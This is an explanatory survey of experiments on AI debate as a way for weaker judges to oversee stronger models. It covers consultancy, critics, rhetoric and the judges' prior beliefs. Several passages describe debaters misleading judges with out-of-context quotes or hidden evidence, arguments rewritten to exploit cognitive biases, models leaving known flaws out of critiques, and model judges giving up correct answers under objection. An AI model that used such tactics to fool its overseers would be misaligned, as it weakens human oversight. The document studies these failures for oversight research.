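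On easier questions, a model judge was right 73.5 per cent of the time after hearing one consultant, 82.2 per cent after hearing two and 82.5 per cent after a debate, so nearly all of the gain came from hearing both sides. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7, 62.0 and 65.7 per cent, so more than a third of the gain came from the debate itself. For the tutoring recommendation, a district might get much of the benefit of a debate by asking for separate cases for and against expansion.

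### What a verified quotation proves

Verifying a quotation proves only that the words are in the story, not who spoke them, what they meant in context or whether they support the claim. For example, "Scores rose 8 points at 12 schools" could be an exact quotation from a district's report and still leave out the district's other schools.

One of Khan and colleagues' debates was about what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. The right answer was that he was looking for a source of protein. The debater defending the wrong answer quoted a line about "scouting the place for thrill tourists" and attributed it to Paul, although the narrator says it. The opponent pointed out the mistake twice but never quoted the surrounding lines, which would have shown who was speaking. The judge narrowly chose the wrong answer, partly because the software had verified the quotation.

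In another debate, the opponent did put the quotation back in context. One side said that a boy called Eddie taught his friend Teena about isotopes on a hike, and quoted his explanation. The other side quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is, which showed that the conversation happened at home after the hike. The judge chose the right answer with 85 per cent confidence.

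Michael and colleagues ran the same question under each of their protocols, which shows more directly what an opponent adds. The question is about a Russian spy called Pashkov, who sells ammunition to two Cuban agents. The judge has to decide whether he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans or to take the blame for his own plans. The second answer is correct, but Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," which seems to confirm the first.

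In the debate between people, the opponent showed that Pashkov later left the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car and that the Cubans were arrested. After three rounds, the judge was 99 per cent sure of the right answer. In the human consultancy, the consultant kept returning to Pashkov's remark. When the judge asked for evidence on the other side, the consultant mentioned the arrest but not that Pashkov had planted the invoice. After eleven turns, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60 per cent confidence and suspected that the consultant was hiding something. When two models debated the question, both quoted Pashkov's remark to support their own side. The judge called the argument circular and was 65 per cent confident in the right answer.

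A judge can sometimes uncover missing context that an opponent would otherwise point out. One consultant argued that the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person with a surgically altered body, was superhuman powers, and quoted "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". The judge kept asking for the text on either side of the quotation and learned that few people had volunteered, and that a law let convicts shorten their sentences by becoming changelings. The judge eventually chose the right answer, that the benefit was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences.

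Software could show the surrounding lines automatically, which would probably have corrected the mistake about Paul without an opponent's help. It wouldn't have helped with Pashkov, because the invoice turns up much later in the story and somebody who knew the whole story had to realise that it mattered.

Quotations are also a poor way to prove that a text leaves something out. In Parrish and colleagues' second study, one writer argued that an alien ship was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters, and quoted the ship saying that its masters wanted them unharmed. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but no single line can prove that, so the counter-argument quoted the ship saying that its masters wanted to "question and examine" the passengers. In a debate, the judge can also count it against the bounty hunter claim if the side defending it never quotes a line that mentions them,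 though the same omission by a consultant is much weaker evidence.

Khan and colleagues' analysis of 161 wrong verdicts suggests that judges usually fail because they don't see the evidence they need. In 67 per cent of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater defending the correct answer chose poor quotations, and in 26 per cent the correct answer was hard to support with quotations. The judge made an invalid leap of logic in only 2 per cent. But the analysis doesn't cover correct verdicts that judges reached through bad arguments.

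In one of Michael and colleagues' debates, both answer options were wrong. The question asked for the specialties of two doctors, and the options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". One debater quoted the story to show that the specialties were medicine and surgery, but still had to defend "Blood, Brain". The judge chose "Unknown", which was scored as correct.

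## When the judge sees everything but is less able

The judges in the story experiments lacked information rather than ability, and most could probably have answered the questions by reading the whole story. Someone supervising a more capable model may instead have all the evidence but be unable to tell what follows from it. This is a capability gap, in which debaters and judge see the same material but the debaters reason about it better.

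Experiments in which the judge sees everything but is less able than the debaters come closer to testing whether reasons support a claim. In the story debates, a debater could win by quoting a line the judge hadn't seen. If the judge already has the whole problem and the proposed answer, a debater has to show that the answer is right or wrong. In the tutoring case, the official would have every school's scores but wouldn't know which schools to compare.

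### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the judge couldn't see the article that the debaters could read, as in the story experiments. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, everyone saw the same question and two answers. The ninth added images that everyone could see. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

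Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer, but beating consultancy is easier than beating a judge who answers alone. On the five tasks with nothing hidden, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Of the two judges in between, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. The GPT-3.5 result would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence when it is the only gain among four judges. Kenton and colleagues suspect the judges did poorly with debates partly because developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates.

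The results were more encouraging when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Judges in open debate were slightly less accurate than those in open consultancy when the first debater had chosen the right answer, but much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one.

On the five tasks, the stronger model chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time. Suppose adding an opponent costs the judge $a$ points of accuracy when the chosen answer is right and gains $b$ points when it is wrong. Overall accuracy then rises only if

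$$0.16\,b > 0.84\,a, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b > 5.25\,a.$$

The best judge's overall accuracy stayed about the same, and the weaker judges' accuracy fell. The opponent may still be useful if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

### A critic for code, logic and mathematics

Elasky and colleagues tested the set-up with a single proposal, in which the critic may agree or disagree with the proposer. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The proposer and critic were copies of one model, and the judge was a weaker model. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 63 per cent of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13 per cent.

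Because a judge who accepts everything can still score well on accuracy, Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1. They calculate an F1 score for how well the judge identifies correct answers and another for how well it identifies incorrect ones, each given by

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}},$$

and take the average. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 61 per cent of the puzzles, so a judge who accepted all its answers would get 0.76 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, and a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

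In the Gemini experiment, the proposer solved 75 puzzles and got 45 wrong. After a consultancy, the judge accepted 74 of the correct answers but 22 of the wrong ones. After a debate, it accepted all 75 correct answers and only 10 wrong ones. The judge's F1 rose from 0.87 to 0.94 for correct answers and from 0.67 to 0.88 for wrong ones, and macro-F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.91.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairings on olympiad-style mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for all eight pairings, with the debaters' model named first. In the "answer only" column, the judge saw only the proposer's solution.

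| Task | Models | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
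| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On logic and code, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. On mathematics, debate beat consultancy in two of three pairings, but consultancy made judges worse there, because hearing the proposer defend its answer led them to accept more wrong ones. The gpt-oss judge did about as well with the answer alone as with a full debate, so debate beat consultancy for that judge only because consultancy had made it worse. Debate clearly beat the answer alone in four of the eight pairings.

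The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues told judges to work through an example, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to call an answer wrong only if they had a concrete input on which it failed, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Removing these instructions raised the larger Qwen judge's score on code after a consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 but hardly changed its score after a debate, which halved debate's advantage to 7 points. The gpt-oss judge got worse without them, partly because it produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read. The last two instructions set a standard and a burden of proof, but Elasky and colleagues removed all four together, so we don't know what each one did.

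A commenter on the June post objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split, so debate could score better without improving judgement. Elasky and colleagues replied that if two judges guessed at random, one accepting answers as often as the larger Qwen judge did after debate and the other as often as it did after consultancy, their scores on code would differ by only about 1 point, whereas the real difference was 14. Plain accuracy also rose in all five pairings where debate beat consultancy, by 8 to 11 points on logic and code but by only 2.5 and 5 points on mathematics.

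### When a critic is worth hearing

Every debater on logic and code was better at checking answers than at producing them, even in the pairings where debate failed. Elasky and colleagues propose two more demanding conditions for debate to work. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than trust them.

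The first condition is easy to believe, since a critic that is no better than the judge can add little. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the larger Qwen judge with the debaters' own model, debate's advantage on code fell from 14 points to 3, because the new judge already did well without a critic.

One of the programming problems shows what they mean by checking. The program had to build a tree, a branching network, with $n$ nodes and subtree sizes that add up to $s$. The proposer's program treated the task as impossible only if $s$ was less than $n$, but the smallest sum a tree can have is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge then tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, a small case it hadn't thought of on its own, and found that the smallest possible sum was 5, so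 it could reject the program without solving the problem itself.

On another problem, the proposer's program printed 4 for the input 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic identified that input but wrongly predicted that the program would print 0. The gpt-oss judge responded by citing a special rule for 0 that the program did not contain, and accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence.

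Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts with correct verdicts and note whether the judge had checked anything itself, for example by tracing the code. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges checked at least 91 per cent of the time when there was a critic. In the failed pairings, adding a critic made judges check less. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82 per cent of consultancies but only 31 per cent of debates, and the small Qwen judge's rate fell from 67 to 53 per cent. When these judges saw only the critic's first message, they checked 16 and 25 per cent of the time, respectively. No person reviewed the labels, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain drops this large.

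It is less clear that checking made debate work. In both failed pairings, the critic also had no real advantage over the judge, so we can't tell which missing condition caused the failures. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, which we would also see if the judge simply copied the critic.

The June post concedes that the judge's behaviour is "likely just rubber stamping". For the larger Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it got right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some drop is to be expected, since questions that mislead the critic are probably harder. The drop still suggests that judges have trouble resisting a mistaken critic, even if they appear to do their own checking. A judge who copies a good critic will reach accurate verdicts, but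 those verdicts provide no evidence beyond the critic's opinion about whether the proposer's reasons are sound.

### Does anybody need to reply?

Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings where debate helped on logic and code, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. For the Gemini models, the shorter version cost about 13 cents per puzzle, compared with 49 cents for the full debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one.

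A debate without replies is a critique, and before most of these debate experiments took place, researchers had shown that critiques help. Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models had information about problems that they left out of their critiques. An incentive to win might make a critic mention these problems, though none of these experiments tested that. Elasky and colleagues cite McAleese and colleagues (2024) for a similar benefit to people reviewing model-written code, and warn that critics can invent problems.

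Their own critics also objected to correct answers, in less than 2 per cent of all cases on the puzzles and 3 to 11 per cent on code. About a third of the smaller Qwen critic's objections on code were to programs that worked. In one case, the larger Qwen critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a step that updates a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace.

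A rebuttal ought to expose this kind of mistake, so it is surprising that rebuttals made so little difference. One likely reason is that the better critics raised few false objections. Another is that a program is complete as written, so the proposer can't add anything to it, but in the tutoring debate the proposer could answer the critic with a new fact about earlier scores. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful for arguments with missing premises, but nobody has tested this with a capability gap.

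Rebuttals can also lead the judge to a wrong verdict. In some debates, the proposer and critic both correctly described a program as working, and a judge that had seen only the first messages agreed. After the rebuttals, the judge reported a bug that did not exist. In one case, it reported that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line above prevented that. These results come from debates used to check answers, and rebuttals may still be useful in training.

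The commenter on the June post also said that a critic free to agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and that researchers should test debaters who are trying to win. This criticism is fair, because although a critic that gives its honest opinion is useful to a judge, the results don't show how well the judge would do against a capable critic trying to get a correct answer rejected.

### Asking the debaters to agree

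Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the contest with collaboration. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

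Jiang and colleagues compared this with debate on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept only questions that one model in the pair got right and the other got wrong. The judges were two small models.

| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
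| Two independent consultancies | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

One of the two answers was always right, so guessing at random would have scored 50 per cent. These judges therefore gained nothing from the debates except a shortlist of two answers, and they did better when the models never replied to each other.

Disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each set of questions. The two stronger groups of judges did about 3 to 4 points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict, while weaker ones find it easier to verify an agreed answer.

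However, the judges do not seem to have verified much. The two models agreed on 98 per cent of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge in this analysis, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The protocol works for weak judges because they have almost nothing left to decide. In more than a third of the questions, the models agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. GPT-4o changed its answer especially often, moving from wrong to right in 50 per cent of its recorded decisions and from right to wrong in 36 per cent.

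A judge who knew which model in each pair was stronger and always believed it would have done slightly better than one using disagreement resolution, because the stronger model's initial answer was right 64.6 per cent of the time on average. The discussion improved accuracy for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, where the judges averaged 67.6 per cent and the stronger model 64.9 per cent. It reduced accuracy for the other pair, where the figures were 56.5 and 64.4 per cent.

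Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the truth, and say that their protocol is as vulnerable as debate if one of them isn't. Finding the crux could still help someone check whether a model's reasons support its claims, because it shows what to look up, whichever answer the models settle on. But that person would get this benefit from the record of the disagreement, and these judges mostly relied on the final answer.

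### What happens as the gap grows

Debate adds little if the judge is as able as the debaters, but a judge who is too weak can't use it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly success falls as the gap in ability between judge and debaters widens. They had many models judge each other's debates and gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. They compared both ratings with the model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

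On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but hardly more persuasive debaters. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, while on a fourth, neither judging nor persuasiveness changed much with capability. These results are encouraging for debate because they suggest that improving the judge helps, while improving the debaters doesn't make the right verdict much harder to reach.

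Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the chance of successful oversight across a general gap of 400 points. In chess, a player with that lead has an expected score of about 91 per cent. They also allowed for a chain of checks, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Debate had an estimated success rate of 51.7 per cent, compared with 9 to 14 per cent for three other oversight games. However, a judge who guesses is right in half of all debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. By this estimate, a judge facing a 400-point gap learns almost nothing from debate.

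I don't put much weight on the exact figure. It comes from extending straight lines fitted to models from 2025 and earlier, and Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what people like in an answer. Gemini 3 Flash judged puzzles well after debates even though it could solve only an eighth of them by itself, so a model that is much worse at solving problems isn't necessarily much worse at judging them. Solving a puzzle requires finding the rule, while a judge with a good critic may only need to see that one square of the grid breaks it.

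### Right answers with bad arguments

All of these experiments used questions with known answers and scored each verdict by whether it matched the answer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) explains that a correct verdict gives us less confidence that a protocol will work elsewhere if we don't know which error the judge thought it had found. To address this, the paper collects long solutions in which experts have marked the errors.

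The problem is clearest in mathematics. In a pilot debate that Elasky and colleagues describe, the proposer had to find the largest possible value of a ratio. It got the right number but asserted without proof that a certain kind of sequence was the best one. The critic accepted this, although the whole solution depended on it. If a judge had rejected the solution for that reason, the verdict would have counted as a mistake in the experiment.

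According to an earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, Elasky and colleagues collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, but the models still reached correct answers this way. They concluded that final answers were a poor way to test debate on mathematics and suggested grading the steps against a rubric instead. The mathematics results in the June update still use final answers, so we can learn little from them about whether judges could recognise a sound proof.

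With code, a hidden test can mark a correct program wrong. One problem in BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, asked for a list of the dates in a range, including the first and the last. For 1 to 10 January, that makes ten days, but the hidden test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge accepted them, so the test marked all three wrong. Elasky and colleagues had models review all 1,140 tasks. The models found problems with 57 per cent of them, so the main experiments used other tasks.

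An argument such as the tutoring recommendation has no hidden test. When the critic pointed out the smallest possible tree, the judge could work out the result and be certain of it. The official can see that an easier test might explain the higher scores, but has to decide how likely that is and whether the other evidence makes up for it. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can break such questions into smaller claims that a judge can check, but they say their experiments don't show this. To find out, an experimenter would need experts to rate how well each argument supports its claim, and would have to decide what to do when they disagree.

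## Judges' prior beliefs and the pull of rhetoric

A judge with enough ability and all the evidence can still give a verdict that the arguments don't support. The district official may have run a tutoring scheme years ago and dismiss the critic's point about the other schools because of a prior belief about tutoring. Or the official may have no view on tutoring but be swayed by how the argument is put, siding with the critic because the critic sounds like a statistician.

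Relying on a prior belief isn't always a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim $c$ is true after hearing the evidence $E$ are

$$\frac{\Pr(c \mid E)}{\Pr(\neg c \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(c)}{\Pr(\neg c)} \times \frac{\Pr(E \mid c)}{\Pr(E \mid \neg c)}.$$

Suppose the official starts with odds of 4 to 1 that expansion is right, and the evidence in the debate is twice as likely if expansion is wrong. The odds fall to 2 to 1, so the official should still think expansion is probably right. But the evidence counted against the claim, so an official ruling on the proposer's reasons should say they don't support it. Experiments on prior beliefs ask judges which answer is true, but they also record each judge's answer before the debate, which shows how much the debate changed that answer.

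### Debates about unfamiliar science

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Each pair has one true and one false statement, and each statement fits a broader belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement in that pair is that the United States banned such flights.

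Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The judges were 507 people recruited online, about half of whom held the false belief about their topic. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and chose again.

| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
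| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The number of correct answers from the 92 judges rose from 38 (41.3 per cent) before the debate to 53 (57.6 per cent) after it. A rise this large would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time, but it probably overstates the benefit of debate. This group started well below 50 per cent, while the other groups started close to it, so some of the rise may be recovery from an unlucky start. If all 92 judges had guessed after the debate, they would have got at least 53 right about 9 per cent of the time.

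The two groups that went on to a discussion had also read debates about the question they were answering. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 per cent, which is better evidence that debate helped. The advantage over consultancy is less certain, because a nine-point difference in final accuracy between groups of 92 and 80 people would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

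Judges in the third row of the table answered a different question after the debate. For example, after reading about American policy in the 1970s, they had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A judge whose broader belief had changed should get this right too. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, but these judges' accuracy of 58.4 per cent was not significantly better than chance. They also note that these judges did almost exactly as well as those asked about the debated statement. However, the true difference between the two groups could be anything from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit may have carried over fully or mostly disappeared.

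Judges' confidence was a somewhat useful guide to whether they were right. In the debate group and the group that went on to a discussion among people, 61.3 per cent of all verdicts were right, compared with 75 per cent of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

The debater defending the false statement had to argue against what it knew and come up with evidence, which the judges had no sources to check. A judge who chose the false statement may have been right that the stated reasons, if true, would support it. The scores don't distinguish such a judge from one who was fooled by a bad argument.

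### Claims people already argue about

Most people have stronger feelings about COVID-19 than about quantum computers. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics. They judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies about 121 factual claims. GPT-4o argued in both formats and could cite sources, and the judges could ask questions.

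Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and by 4.7 points for sceptics. The difference for sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2 in the text, but below 0.01 in a chart caption).

Before the debates, people with mainstream views were right 64.2 per cent of the time and sceptics 62.0 per cent. Their general beliefs evidently had little effect on how accurately they judged specific claims, such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The study is therefore weaker evidence that debate can overcome entrenched beliefs than it first appears to be.

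The judges weren't especially stubborn. When a consultant disagreed with a judge's first answer, the judge switched about 60 per cent of the time. The rate was 75 per cent when the consultant was right, but still 51 per cent when the consultant was wrong. Debate helped mainstream judges mainly by stopping them from giving up correct answers, which they did in 22.9 per cent of consultancies but only 8.6 per cent of debates.

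Rahman and colleagues also measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies, which left them so overconfident that they would have done better to say 50 per cent every time. After debates they scored 0.231, only slightly better than 0.25.

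### Checking an answer one already believes

A judge's prior belief may come from knowing that the model is usually right. The judge may then look for signs that it is right again. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching it online and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The model was right on 75 per cent of the questions, and the participants ended up right on 73 to 74 per cent, so they would have done just as well by accepting all its answers.

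The research raised participants' confidence in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This reasoning puts the burden of proof on anyone who doubts the model, and a person who knows little about surgery will rarely meet it.

Half the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These didn't improve accuracy. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Each set included at least one useful question, but participants didn't know which.

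A critic could raise the objection that these participants never found, but the main experiment had no critic. An earlier experiment with 192 people came closer. All of them could question GPT-3.5, the model they were supposed to be checking, and half also read a short argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, roughly level with the model's own 75 per cent, while the others were right 69 per cent of the time.

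According to *Confirmation bias*, a judge ideally wouldn't know which answer the model favours. This is possible in a debate between rival answers, but when a critic attacks a single proposal, the judge knows which answer the proposer favours and may defer to it.

### Giving beliefs to model judges

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with model judges, which mostly knew the facts already. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, the only significant gain among judges without an assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

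To imitate people with prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues told some judges to hold the true belief about a topic and others to hold the false one. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy hardly changed after the debates, but it rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the false one. Reading a case for the assigned belief seems to have strengthened it slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcame the false belief more often after the debates, with its accuracy rising from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

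These results are hard to interpret because the judges had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that didn't change its answer may simply have given more weight to the first instruction.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o profiles based on their human judges, including age, politics and views on COVID-19. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 78.5 per cent of the time when it had a profile and the debaters knew that profile, compared with 69.8 per cent without a profile and 70.1 per cent for the human judges. But it agreed with the human judges' verdicts on debates slightly less often with a profile (66.1 per cent) than without one (67.9 per cent), so a model given a particular person's profile would be a poor guide to how that person would rule.

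### Changing how an argument is put

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how rhetoric affects judges, using debates about four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and the judges read only the debate. A model then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as a preference for longer answers or technical language, a tendency to stick with early information, or a failure to notice fallacies. It did this for the true side as often as for the false one, which separates the effect of rhetoric from the effect of the truth.

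Each of 369 people judged one debate. The side that spoke first won 66.9 per cent of verdicts when its own arguments were manipulated, and 49.7 per cent when its opponent's were. Half of that difference, 8.6 points, is the estimated shift towards the manipulated side, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four manipulations ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, with only about 75 judges for each.

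Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if at least one of six model judges changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on a model, and a typical attempt would probably have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win also selects for arguments that work, over far more attempts, so its effect could be larger.

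This selection also makes it harder to tell what persuaded the judges, because some of the versions that passed may have made a better case. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so a judge who found them more convincing may have been responding to that reason as well as to the length.

Liu and colleagues also left out a major part of debate by keeping the opponent's speeches unchanged. The opponent still answered the original argument and never pointed out the padding or the fallacy. The study is evidence that rhetoric can sway judges, but it doesn't show whether an opponent who replied to the manipulated argument could have prevented this.

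The results are also less consistent than the estimate suggests. In the unaltered debates, the side that spoke first won 70.8 per cent of the verdicts, slightly more than when the rewriting favoured it. The rewriting therefore seemed to help only the side that spoke second. Only 72 judges assessed the unaltered debates, so this pattern may be due to chance.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this as an advantage for the first speaker. But they kept the speaking order the same within each story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder. In the 2025 experiment on moral dilemmas, model judges favoured whoever spoke second.

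### Telling rhetoric from reasons

Warning judges about rhetoric may not make them more accurate. After giving their verdicts, judges in Liu and colleagues' study said whether they had noticed biased arguments. In the manipulated debates, 30 per cent correctly identified which side's arguments were biased, and 11 per cent also identified the type of manipulation. Nearly half the judges of unaltered debates also reported bias.

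Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. But they were no better at finding the culprit (52 per cent compared with 51), because the manipulated side was right half the time. A judge who marks down every argument that sounds manipulative will reject some true claims. Some judges may also have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

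In one of the stories, a guest steals a diamond necklace. The thief wore high heels that left marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect was a colonel with large coat pockets. Of the 34 judges who gave physical evidence as their main reason, 29 named the thief, but only 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons did. Many of the judges who were wrong thought the pockets had given the colonel an opportunity.

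Large pockets are about as likely whether or not the colonel took the necklace, so by Bayes' rule they should hardly change the odds. The heel marks are evidence of where the thief had walked. It might help judges more to ask how likely each fact would be if the other suspect were guilty than to look for biased language, although nobody has tested this. In another story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, so telling judges to prefer it would be too crude.

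### Model judges that give way

A model judge may also be too ready to change its answer. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each a different answer, with reasoning, written by another model. Sometimes the new answer came as a user's objection to the model's own, and sometimes the model saw both side by side and had to choose between them.

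Seven of the eight models switched to the other answer more often when it came as an objection than when they saw both answers side by side. On average, the models switched 56.1 per cent of the time after an objection and 43.6 per cent of the time in the side-by-side comparison. Llama 3.3 70B gave up correct answers 80 per cent of the time after an objection and 43 per cent of the time in the side-by-side comparison, although the reasoning was the same.

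The models gave way even more often when the user stated what the answer should be without giving reasons. They accepted the user's answer 84.5 per cent of the time overall, and 75.7 per cent of the time when their own answer had been right. The objection with reasoning came with an instruction to weigh it against the earlier answer, whereas a model could have taken the bare statement as an order, so the result doesn't necessarily show that the models preferred assertion to argument. These models were from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

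This suggests that a model judging a debate should read both sides together before committing to an answer. Most debate experiments already work this way, but when the judge can question the debaters, the exchange is closer to a user challenging a model. Asking the judge for an answer before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did, helps measure how the judge's answer changes, but it may also affect the verdict.

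### Using several judges

If judges make different mistakes, a vote should cancel some of them out. Suppose three judges vote and each is independently right with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

If each judge independently has a probability $p$ of being right, then when $p$ is 0.6 the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time with three judges and 71 per cent with seven. When $p$ is 0.4, those figures fall to 35 and 29 per cent. Adding judges makes the majority more accurate when $p$ is above 0.5 and less accurate when it is below, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem.

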